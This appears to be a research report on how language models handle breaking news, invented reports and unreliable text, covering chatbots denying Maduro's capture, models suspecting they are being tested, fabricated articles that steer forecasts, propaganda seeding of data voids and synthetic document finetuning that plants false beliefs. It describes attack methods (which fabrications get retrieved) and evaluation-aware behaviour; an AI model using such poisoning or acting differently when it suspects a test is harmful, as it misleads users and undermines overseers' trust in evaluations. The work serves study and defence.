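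Researchers have begun to combine truth discovery with language models. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (Kucuk, Paton and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on resolving conflicts in tables directly, and they beat older truth-discovery methods on all three datasets. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) applies a method that allows for dependence between sources to conflicting answers from AI agents. Both papers deal with conflicting answers, so they don't directly solve the case where every available page repeats the same story.

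*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) is a closer fit. It uses a language model to judge the answers of AI agents that search the web. The judge is instructed to trace each cited page's support for the main claim to its original source. Pages that repost or paraphrase one another, or republish the same press release, count as one source. An answer passes only if its citations rest on evidence gathered separately at least twice, such as in different interviews or datasets. Tracing sources this way is the right approach for a minor event, though a true report with only one source would fail the test. The judge can also group pages correctly only if they contain clues to their origin, such as "according to AP", and the British newspapers of 2006 rarely included any.

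## Why do models deny real events that came after their training?

In the experiments described so far, models mostly erred by accepting claims too readily. Some chatbots made the opposite error on 3 January 2026, when they told people that a major news event had not happened.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early that day, US forces struck Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours later (Fortune, 2026). Brian Barrett, WIRED's executive editor, then asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro.

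The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes two of the answers in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the question to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people confusing sanctions with military action. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Marcus notes that accurate reports were already online.

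Claude and Google's Gemini got the news right. According to msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News*, a blog summary of WIRED's article, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first said it had no information about such an event as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched the web and summarised the morning's news. Gemini 3 confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. The blog makes a serious mistake about the event, but Marcus also reports that both chatbots answered correctly.

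Neither Claude nor ChatGPT had any information about the capture from training. Claude reported this gap, while ChatGPT treated it as proof that the capture hadn't happened. ChatGPT's training cutoff was September 2024, before the capture, so the gap was not evidence either way.

The question was better evidence, since people are much more likely to ask why a president was captured if he really was. Suppose the chance of a capture in the 15 months after the cutoff was 1%, and the question was 20 times as likely to be asked if the capture had happened. The probability of a capture then rises to 17%, which justifies neither confirming it nor answering "That didn't happen."

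Chatbots had already made similar errors after the American activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. Several, including Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI, spread false or contradictory information and in some cases denied the shooting, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an incident summary that is itself labeled "AI generated".

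### The decision not to search

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the main fault was inconsistent decisions about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

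Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching uses computing power and slows the answer. Routing software decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, and companies don't disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that the service had flagged one question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that Perplexity used less computing power on it and may have relied on outdated data. If routing software treats surprising questions as suspect, it may not search for the most surprising news.

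One later test can't prove that the routing was inconsistent. OpenAI had apparently already fixed this error when Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, so a manual correction could explain the right answer on 5 January. Other evidence does suggest inconsistency. In a test published on 5 January, Republic World (2026) found that ChatGPT still called the reports speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed them. In April, a blogger published a long argument in which ChatGPT denied both Maduro's capture and Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor of New York (In That Howling Infinite, *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, 2026), so any January correction had evidently not reached every conversation.

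The Tow Center is probably right that searching would have prevented the January denials, and it calls the failure a product defect. But a model that didn't search could still have answered "I don't know", and some models have doubted real events even when given search results.

### How the denial returned to the web

Search results can also contain the denial. WIRED asked chatbots about a real event and ChatGPT got it wrong, but two web pages presented that error as a success. Within a day, the msinformationtech blog described WIRED's test as being about a "hypothetical, fabricated news event". The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* claimed that WIRED had tested chatbots with "a fabricated scenario", and that ChatGPT had disagreed with a "false premise".

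The msinformationtech post contains signs of its mistake. It says that Claude found numerous news sources and that Gemini cited 15, including The Guardian, which would be hard to explain if WIRED had made the event up. The post accounts for this by describing Claude's summary as covering the morning's events "as they would have been reported if real". It also calls late 2025 "a future date", although it is dated 4 January 2026. A person or a program could have made these errors, and the pages don't show which.

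Both pages rely on WIRED's article and offer no evidence of their own that the capture was fictional, so a model that found them should check that article instead of counting them as two denials. Reports from the major news agencies would quickly outweigh such pages after the fall of a president, but two such pages could be half of what a search returns about a county official's resignation.

### A wrong idea of the date

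A model might call a real event false, instead of saying that it doesn't know, for at least four reasons. It may assume that the date is still close to its training cutoff, or hold an outdated belief so firmly that new reports don't change it. Training may have made it too quick to reject premises as false. Or it may treat the surprising news as part of a test. Experiments clearly show that existing beliefs can make models resist accurate evidence. They also show that models can be wrong about the date, but not that this causes denial. There is much weaker evidence that models deny real events because they were trained to reject false premises or because they suspect a test.

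In the best-known case of a model getting the date wrong, Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried the model without search a day before its release on 18 November 2025. It called his evidence of the date fabricated until he turned search on. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's main training data ran only through 2024, and it apologised once it had access to current information.

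Some doubt was reasonable, since a user can fake a news article and the model had no way to check. But companies release models months after their training cutoff, and people then use them for a year or more. A model's default estimate of the date should therefore be well past its cutoff. A model with data through 2024 should have treated a claim that the year was 2025 as plausible.

Users had reported the same problem with the previous version. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one person found that the model gave the right date in Google's web app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, a tool for developers. Another user suggested that the web app gave the model tools for finding the date. If so, the model may have been wrong in AI Studio because it lacked the date, though the two services may have differed in other ways.

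Search access did not always stop a model from doubting real events. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its visible reasoning had treated the 2026 search results as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", partly because they mentioned a second Trump term. When asked about leading language models, it called real models such as GPT-5.2 speculative. The post reports that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

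### The stated year and the implied year

A model can state one year while its grammar implies another, and the two rest on different internal mechanisms, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). To find the implied year, they gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured the probabilities of the next word. "Was" or "were" places the year in the past, while "is", "are" or "will" places it in the present or future. The implied year is the first for which the past forms are less likely:

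$$y_{\text{implied}} = \min\{\,y : P_y(\text{was, were}) < P_y(\text{is, are, will})\,\}$$

For 13 base models, which have had no chat training, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. To find the stated year, the researchers asked for the current year in ten ways. Base models gave scattered answers. Models answered consistently only after finetuning on example conversations, and their answer depended on the years in those examples. When the researchers added 200 years to every date in the examples, the stated year also rose by 200, but the implied year hardly changed.

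They then looked for the mechanisms in OLMo2-7B, an open model, and found that a single direction in its internal activity controlled the tense. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another changed the tense to match the first year. They found no common mechanism for the stated year, and the parts of the model that mattered depended on how they worded the question.

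Finally, they added "The current year is [year]" to the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions before a conversation, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B, a small model they had finetuned with such prompts, stated the chosen year in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7%. Some of the other models did better on the implied year.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Implied year matched the prompt |
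|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, finetuned with a year in the prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A date in the prompt is probably more useful than the 1.7% figure suggests. A chatbot needs to move its assumed year forward by a year or two, not back to 1900. For OLMo2-1B, 1.7% means that the prompt worked for six of the 351 years tested. The model's implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes must have been among those 12 years, and the prompt worked for about half of them.

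These results suggest that a model told the date may report it correctly but still write as if the present were near its cutoff. They don't show that the year implied by the model's writing makes it reject news, because van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb tense and didn't ask the models whether a report was true.

### What a date in the prompt can do

Models sometimes know a newer fact but favour an older one, and adding a date to the question often helps. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new chief executive or head of state. The models preferred the old name in 4% to 10% of the changes for which they could produce the new one, and heads of state were the worst category for every model. Beginning the question with a date recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases.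 The researchers suggest that older facts may dominate because they appear more often in the training text, but they tested this only indirectly.

Giving a model the current date does not tell it about events it never read about. The model can infer from the date only that its knowledge is out of date, and it has to work out what follows from that. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models reason poorly from a date in the reverse case, when asked to answer as if from the past. Models used more knowledge from after the date when told to "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told to use only information available before then. Both instructions set the same limit, but the second states it directly.

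For current news, a prompt might likewise work better if it gave the date and said that much has happened since training, so an unfamiliar event may well be real. Ding and colleagues did not test such a prompt. A commenter on the Gemini post suggested training models on a similar message, that search results will be as surprising as they would be to someone who had spent months in a cave.

A stated training cutoff can also lead a model to deny real events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onwards, in line with its stated cutoff. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so such a model might deny knowledge of events that were in its training data.

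### Outdated beliefs that resist evidence

A model with the correct date may still have an outdated prior. Years of text describing Maduro as president, for example, make his removal seem unlikely.

*Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' existing beliefs affect their response to evidence. The researchers repeatedly asked seven models whether claims from fact-checking collections were true, without showing them any evidence. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed the models accurate evidence. When a model had been confidently wrong, it switched to the right verdict in only 25% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 corrected itself in 41% of such cases, compared with 67% of cases where its earlier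 verdicts had varied.

The team also collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025 that came after the models' cutoffs. They kept only claims that the models had misjudged without evidence, so the collection doesn't measure how often models deny new events. But the models were generally more willing to accept missing or updated information than to give up a confident error. Given good evidence, a model may therefore correct an outdated belief more easily than a firmly held misconception.

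Simply making models easier to persuade would lead them to accept more false claims. Llama 3 8B, for example, was far more likely to abandon a correct verdict when shown false evidence than to correct a wrong one when shown accurate evidence.

AI systems can also identify the current state of affairs and still act on the old one. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites two tests in which systems did this after reading a history containing a later event that made an earlier belief out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a related error in news questions, where chatbots sometimes inferred what "must have happened" from their prior beliefs instead of reporting what the source said.

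### Resistance to false premises

Barrett asked why the capture had happened, which presupposed that it had. Developers have good reason to train models not to accept such premises automatically. The same study of news chatbots tested each model on 100 questions with false premises. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting them, still accepted 20%, and GPT-5 accepted 64%.

ChatGPT's answer about Maduro would have been good if his capture had been made up, since it rejected the premise and explained how someone might have come to believe it. A model trained only on questions with false premises could learn to respond this way to any unfamiliar premise. To avoid that, the training would also need to include questions about surprising events that really happened.

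Attempts to reduce agreement with users can go too far. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) scored answers at zero if the user's framing didn't affect them and below zero if they moved against it. Claude Haiku started at −0.081, and a method that made most models more neutral pushed it as low as −0.374. But this method changed the prompt, not the training, and the questions weren't about breaking news. The result makes it plausible that excessive resistance to users' premises contributed to the Maduro denials, but doesn't show that it did.

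Another commenter on the Gemini post speculated that training against prompt injection might have a similar effect. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, and attackers often use it to try to convince the model of something strange about its situation. A model trained to distrust such claims might also distrust strange but accurate news.

### Suspicion of a test

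Gemini 3's reasoning often described real news as part of a test. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the model was asked about the US vice president and concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". It treated the correct date in its prompt, in February 2026, as further evidence of a simulation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case in which the model, while editing a nonfiction newsletter about AI, decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025.

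Adding the date can therefore backfire if a model takes it as part of a scenario. But these accounts come from a few users, and the reasoning they saw may be an edited summary of the model's output. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show what determined its answer.

Larger studies confirm that models sometimes suspect they are being tested, though none looked at news. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.2 during ordinary use as well as in tests. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in ordinary use, while the rates in handwritten alignment tests were much further off. Researchers who study false rejection with obviously artificial news stories may therefore cause some of the suspicion themselves.

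The denials above date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they don't show how often current models make the same error. *SayDo* (2026) included newer models, but it tested whether they would carry out hazardous tasks as robots. Where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of those where the model kept controlling the robot. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and there were none in the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. Suspicion didn't consistently change what the models did. In one case, a model decided it was probably in a simulated test where it should refuse, then carried out the instruction.

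Researchers could separate the four causes by asking about the same real event in different ways. If adding the correct date stops a denial, the model probably assumed the wrong date. If a model denies the event when asked why it happened but not when asked whether it happened, resistance to premises is more likely. Showing the model reliable news reports would test whether an outdated belief persists despite the evidence, and moving the question from an obvious test into an ordinary conversation would show whether suspicion of being tested contributes. Each comparison would also need invented events, to check that the model does not also accept more false claims. In a controlled test that included invented reports, models also flagged some genuine news as fabricated (see the next section).

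## What happens when a search returns an invented report?

Some AI systems read recent news to forecast share prices, elections or sports results. Anyone who can get an article into the systems' search results can therefore try to steer a forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how well this works for someone who knows only the question and can only publish an invented story.

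The researchers used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question, a language model wrote a news report of an invented event that favoured one answer and credited the report to a fictional news wire. They searched the web for real reports of the event and read every article before using it. The rest of each archive was genuine news from the two weeks before the forecast, which was too recent to be in the models' training data.

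In the first experiment, the invented article appeared above four genuine passages. It reversed 82% of the stock forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had originally contradicted it. When models repeated their stock forecasts without the article, 17% reversed, partly because many of the forecasts were close to zero. With the article, the reversal rate on stocks ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20. Among the prediction-market questions, sports forecasts reversed least often (51%) and political forecasts most often (88%).

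A forecaster should respond to news, so a reversal isn't always bad reasoning. If only one article in 1,000 is invented, a model with no other information about an article should treat it as genuine. But here there was some reason to doubt the article, because the news wire was unknown and no other passage mentioned the event. The models gave the invented event as their reason in 95% of these forecasts and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%.

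An invented article changed 64% of decisions on stocks, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%. This shows that the models were responding to what the article said, not just to the presence of an extra document. The difference doesn't mean that they find invented news more convincing than real news, because the genuine articles weren't written to favour a particular answer.

The damage done by the invented articles didn't show in the average accuracy of the stock forecasts, which pointed the right way 48% of the time without an article and 52% with one. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. These effects mostly cancelled out because the articles were written before anyone knew the outcome and were right about half the time.

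Contradictory reports did not lower the models' confidence, although they should have. On 41 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie added a second invented article that argued the opposite of the first. Without either article, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. With both articles, that share fell to 31%, about the same as with one. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about which way the price would move.

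### Searching more finds the invention more often

An invented article can mislead a model only if the model's search returns it. Systems that retrieved five passages per question usually missed it. Four of the five designs found it in 2% to 4% of runs, and the fifth found it in 15%.

Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and one from xAI, from their published descriptions. Both make several forecasts for each question, each with its own searches, and at least one search found the article in about 90% of runs. Once found, the article had less influence because it was one of about 22 passages. With three of the models, it reversed 54% of the AIA Forecaster's opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for systems that retrieved only five passages. With Grok 4.20, it still reversed 96%. The 90% figure may be too high for the live web, since the rebuilt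 systems searched archives of only a few thousand passages.

Copies of the article helped the attacker very little. Putting eight in the archive instead of one raised the chance of finding any of them from 21% to 28%. Four versions written from different angles, such as company earnings and the wider economy, raised the chance from 25% to 59%, because different searches led to different versions.

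In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor model compares the forecasts and can search further. In 29% of runs with the invented article, its output noted that the event rested on a single wire report or that other coverage didn't mention it. This doubt was appropriate but rarely affected the answer, because the supervisor could replace the average forecast only when its own confidence was high. It replaced the average in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor did so in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast in the direction the invented article suggested.

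### Suspicion of anything new

The same models gave very different answers when asked directly about the articles. Zhang and Stadie showed each passage to four of the models, with only its date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a "yes", which is the first rate divided by the second.

| Model | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated | Likelihood ratio |
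|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

The models flagged nearly every invented article, but they also flagged almost half of the genuine news, so an invented article was about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one. At that ratio, if one passage in 100 is invented, a flagged passage has only about a 2% chance of being invented.

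Most of this suspicion probably arose because the models had no memory of either the real news or the invented reports. They seem to have treated that unfamiliarity as a sign of fabrication, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

When told that exactly one of five passages was invented, the models picked it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They could therefore rank the passages quite well but were badly calibrated about how many were false.

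Even the ranking seems to depend more on how a story reads than on whether its claims are true. The researchers changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. Three of the models flagged 35% of the altered articles, almost the same as the 34% of unaltered passages they flagged in the same kind of test.

The models also treated an article differently depending on the task. They nearly always said it was fabricated when asked whether it was, but relied on it when asked for a forecast. A well-calibrated model would hold the same belief about the article in both cases. For a single report from an unknown wire service, that belief should usually fall somewhere between dismissing the report and trusting it.

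### What a filter would discard

A developer could use this suspicion as a filter, deleting every flagged passage before the model forecasts. In Zhang and Stadie's test, the filter cut reversals from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without an invented article. But it also deleted 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers had added as controls. Only 37% of the forecasts that were confident without the filter stayed confident in the same direction. Losing a genuine passage would be worse for a minor event, because that passage might be the only report of it.

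Another defence splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median. A single article can then affect only one of the eight forecasts. This cut reversals from 82% to 14%, but four versions of the story from different angles raised them to 38%. The defence also reduced the response to a genuine new article by about a third. It can't distinguish a true exclusive from an invented one, since each appears in only one part.

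Using both defences held reversals to 11% against those four versions, close to the 9% that occurred by chance. Sixteen altered copies of a genuine article still raised the rate to 18%. Even with no attack, the combination discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. Using both defences also requires control of the archive. A system that searches the open web can't split the web into parts, so the filter is the only tested defence it can use.

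Filtering out invented passages doesn't help when every passage is genuine. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged truthful material into social media posts that hinted at a rumour without stating it. In one case, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene early on and later reported his death. A model concluded, with a stated confidence of 0.92, that he was the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of such rumours.

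### When the truth is one search away

Forecasters in Zhang and Stadie's main test had no report that contradicted the invented event. A model should do better when it can find the truth by searching. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Web*. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some deliberately unreliable, and wrote 587 questions about them. They dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer in at least two of four attempts without searching.

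Six OpenAI models could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. The researchers warned the models that some sources were unreliable and asked them to compare several where possible. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results and left everything else unchanged. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models. The other two, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost every question wrong even without the false article.

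| Model | Ordinary search | False article placed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct answer, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, citing a made-up study, and said the $2.5 million figure came from an early draft. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

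The false article hardly changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and page reads per question without it and 6.61 with it. But more searching would not always have helped. On one question about the order of regulatory events, GPT-5 used its tools 162 times and still got the sequence wrong.

The models stated their confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 100, and these numbers stayed high when the false article was present, even though accuracy fell. Expected calibration error and the Brier score got worse for all four models in the table. A user would have had little warning that the answers had become much less reliable.

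Shah and Ozgur also gave 50 questions from one world to people using the same search tool. Participants were right 98% of the time with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. These results show that the questions were answerable, but probably overstate the human advantage, because the same people seem to have answered each question under both conditions. Some may have remembered the true answer from an earlier attempt.

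The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures may be a poor guide to current ones. The false articles were also more likely to mislead a model than a typical bad page, since each contradicted the correct answer in detail and always came first. But Zhang and Stadie's results show that newer models can still detect a conflict between sources without becoming less confident.

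### What happens on the live web

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried a similar trick on real chatbots. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes publishing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. There he claimed that competitive hot dog eating was very popular among technology reporters and cited the results of a contest in South Dakota. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a skilled hot dog eater.

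This is one anecdote and doesn't show how often the trick works. But the chatbots had good reason to doubt the page, because it was on the website of the man it praised. Gizmodo notes that hardly anyone searches for this subject, which made it easy to dominate. Other people would have had little reason to write about the best hot dog eaters in technology journalism, so there would have been no page where a reader could learn that the contest was invented.

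Shopping questions show a similar weakness on a larger scale. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment, and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed to have the worst results, perhaps because fewer genuine pages compete with the fakes.

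Chatbots do much better on well-known propaganda. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes an August audit by NewsGuard in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves a false claim uncorrected but doesn't endorse it, so the 53% figure overstates how often the Chinese chatbots endorsed the claims.

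The language of a question can also affect how often AI tools repeat false claims. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a July audit that put ten pro-China false claims to 11 AI tools. The tools repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language.

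Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found more trouble with fast-moving rumours. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects from wars to royal quarrels. Several models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles about the claims.

The charity Full Fact found that chatbots did better on established civic topics. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff examined chatbots' repeated answers over ten weeks to 22 questions on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. Most errors were of other kinds, such as presenting outdated rules as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four.

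### Why a known falsehood is easier to reject

These results differ largely because of what else the model can find. A widely circulated claim has often been fact-checked, and because the fact-check repeats the claim, a search for the claim is likely to return the denial too. An invented resignation in a small town has no fact-check to find. As with the fact-checked claims that Vykopal and colleagues used, good results on known falsehoods may not carry over to minor events.

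Synthetic Web shows that finding true articles may not be enough for a model to reject a false one. In the penalty example, the true articles gave $2.5 million without mentioning the false figure, whereas the false article mentioned the true figure and explained it away, so it read like a correction. When a search returns a fact-check, the true source is the one that mentions the false claim and explains why it is wrong. This difference may partly explain why chatbots often reject known propaganda but failed so badly in the fictional worlds, although the two tests also used different models and questions.

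Full Fact's experience shows that publishing a fact-check does not guarantee that a model will reject the false claim. The model has to find the page, connect it with the claim and give it enough weight. A fact-check of a new rumour may also appear hours or days after people start asking about it.

How often a chatbot declines to answer matters too. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's audits, chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, as chatbots gained web search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

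Part of the rise from 18% to 35% came from answering more questions. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood on 18% of all questions, or about 26% of those they answered. If they had answered every question at that error rate, the total would have been 26%. The further rise to 35% means either that the answers got worse or that the questions they used to decline were harder. The chatbots also debunked falsehoods more often, so search improved some answers but led to errors on other questions they would previously have declined.

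### Data voids and the dispute over Russian propaganda

Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd coined the term "data void" for a search query that has few or no good results. The hot dog question is an example, as are many questions about a minor appointment, a small brand or a rumour that began an hour ago. A void may go unnoticed until someone fills it, because a search engine or chatbot usually returns the best pages it has, even if they are bad.

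In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether data voids explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a NewsGuard report on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard said the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming. According to Lawfare, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

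*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small study that found little evidence of grooming. Chatbots produced false claims in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, mostly to debunk them, according to *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, an opinion article in Al Jazeera. The references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. An appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no references for the question of whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social, which the researchers classify as a NewsGuard prompt.

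The two error rates, 33% and 5%, conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose claims that Pravda was already spreading, so its figure measures how chatbots handle those claims, not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Alyukov and colleagues used a different mix of questions, and their lower figure depends on that choice. A sample of only obscure questions might have produced more references to Pravda.

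Seeding and data voids can also work together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier findings that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Riddle, a publication about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Germain's page worked the same way because he picked a subject where he would have almost no competition.

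Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that chatbots often cite Pravda sites because they lack better sources. Seeding could still do harm, because without the seeded page the chatbot might have found nothing and said so. The size of the Pravda network doesn't show that seeding works. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, repeating a story barely increased the chance that a model would find it, while covering more angles increased it considerably. If the same is true of the live web, having millions of similar articles matters less than whether one of them answers a question that nobody else has covered.

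An experiment could separate the effect of seeded pages from the effect of scarce reliable coverage by publishing harmless invented claims, varying the amount of each, and asking chatbots about the claims. If reliable coverage removed the errors however many pages had been seeded, publishing more of it would be the better remedy. If the errors persisted, search tools would need to exclude the seeded sites. Reliable coverage of a minor event may never appear, so a chatbot would still have to judge the only page it found.

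Links to Pravda pages show only what chatbots found through search. A false claim learned in training might influence an answer without any link to its source.

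## What do models believe after training on unreliable text?

A false article in a model's training text can influence every conversation the model later has, while one that turns up in a search can mislead it in a single conversation.

### What next-word training rewards

For most of its training, a model predicts the next word of a page, over and over. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which for a page of words $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

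$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words in the text, whether or not they are true. A model therefore lowers its loss on an invented story by predicting its invented details.

Suppose 80 content-farm pages give March as the month in which a mayor resigned, and 20 newspaper pages give April. A model that can't tell the two kinds of page apart minimises its loss by giving March a probability of 80%, which leaves an average loss of 0.50 on that word. A model that recognises newspaper pages can predict April there and March elsewhere, which cuts the loss almost to zero. This gain would be the same if the newspapers were wrong, so training rewards learning which kinds of page make which claims rather than which claims are true.

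Training on unreliable text could still teach a model which sources to trust. Reliable pages tend to agree with one another on many subjects, so a model might learn to recognise them as a group and rely on them more when they report something new. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a 2024 paper by Krasheninnikov and others, proposed something like this. But a question in a chat looks like neither a newspaper nor a content farm. If those sources gave different months for an event, the training loss wouldn't determine which month the model gives in a chat, so researchers would have to find out by experiment.

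### Giving a model a false belief on purpose

It is hard to trace a model's belief to particular pages, so researchers plant beliefs and study the result. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, or training a model further on generated documents that all assert a chosen claim. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) studied the method for use in safety research, such as testing whether a model with harmful aims reveals them when it has a false belief about how people review its work.

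The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model lists the kinds of document that might mention the claim in that world, writes many examples of each, and revises them for consistency. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary web pages. Their main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim and Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the documents is a chat, so a model that later asserts the claim in a chat has carried it over from a different kind of text.

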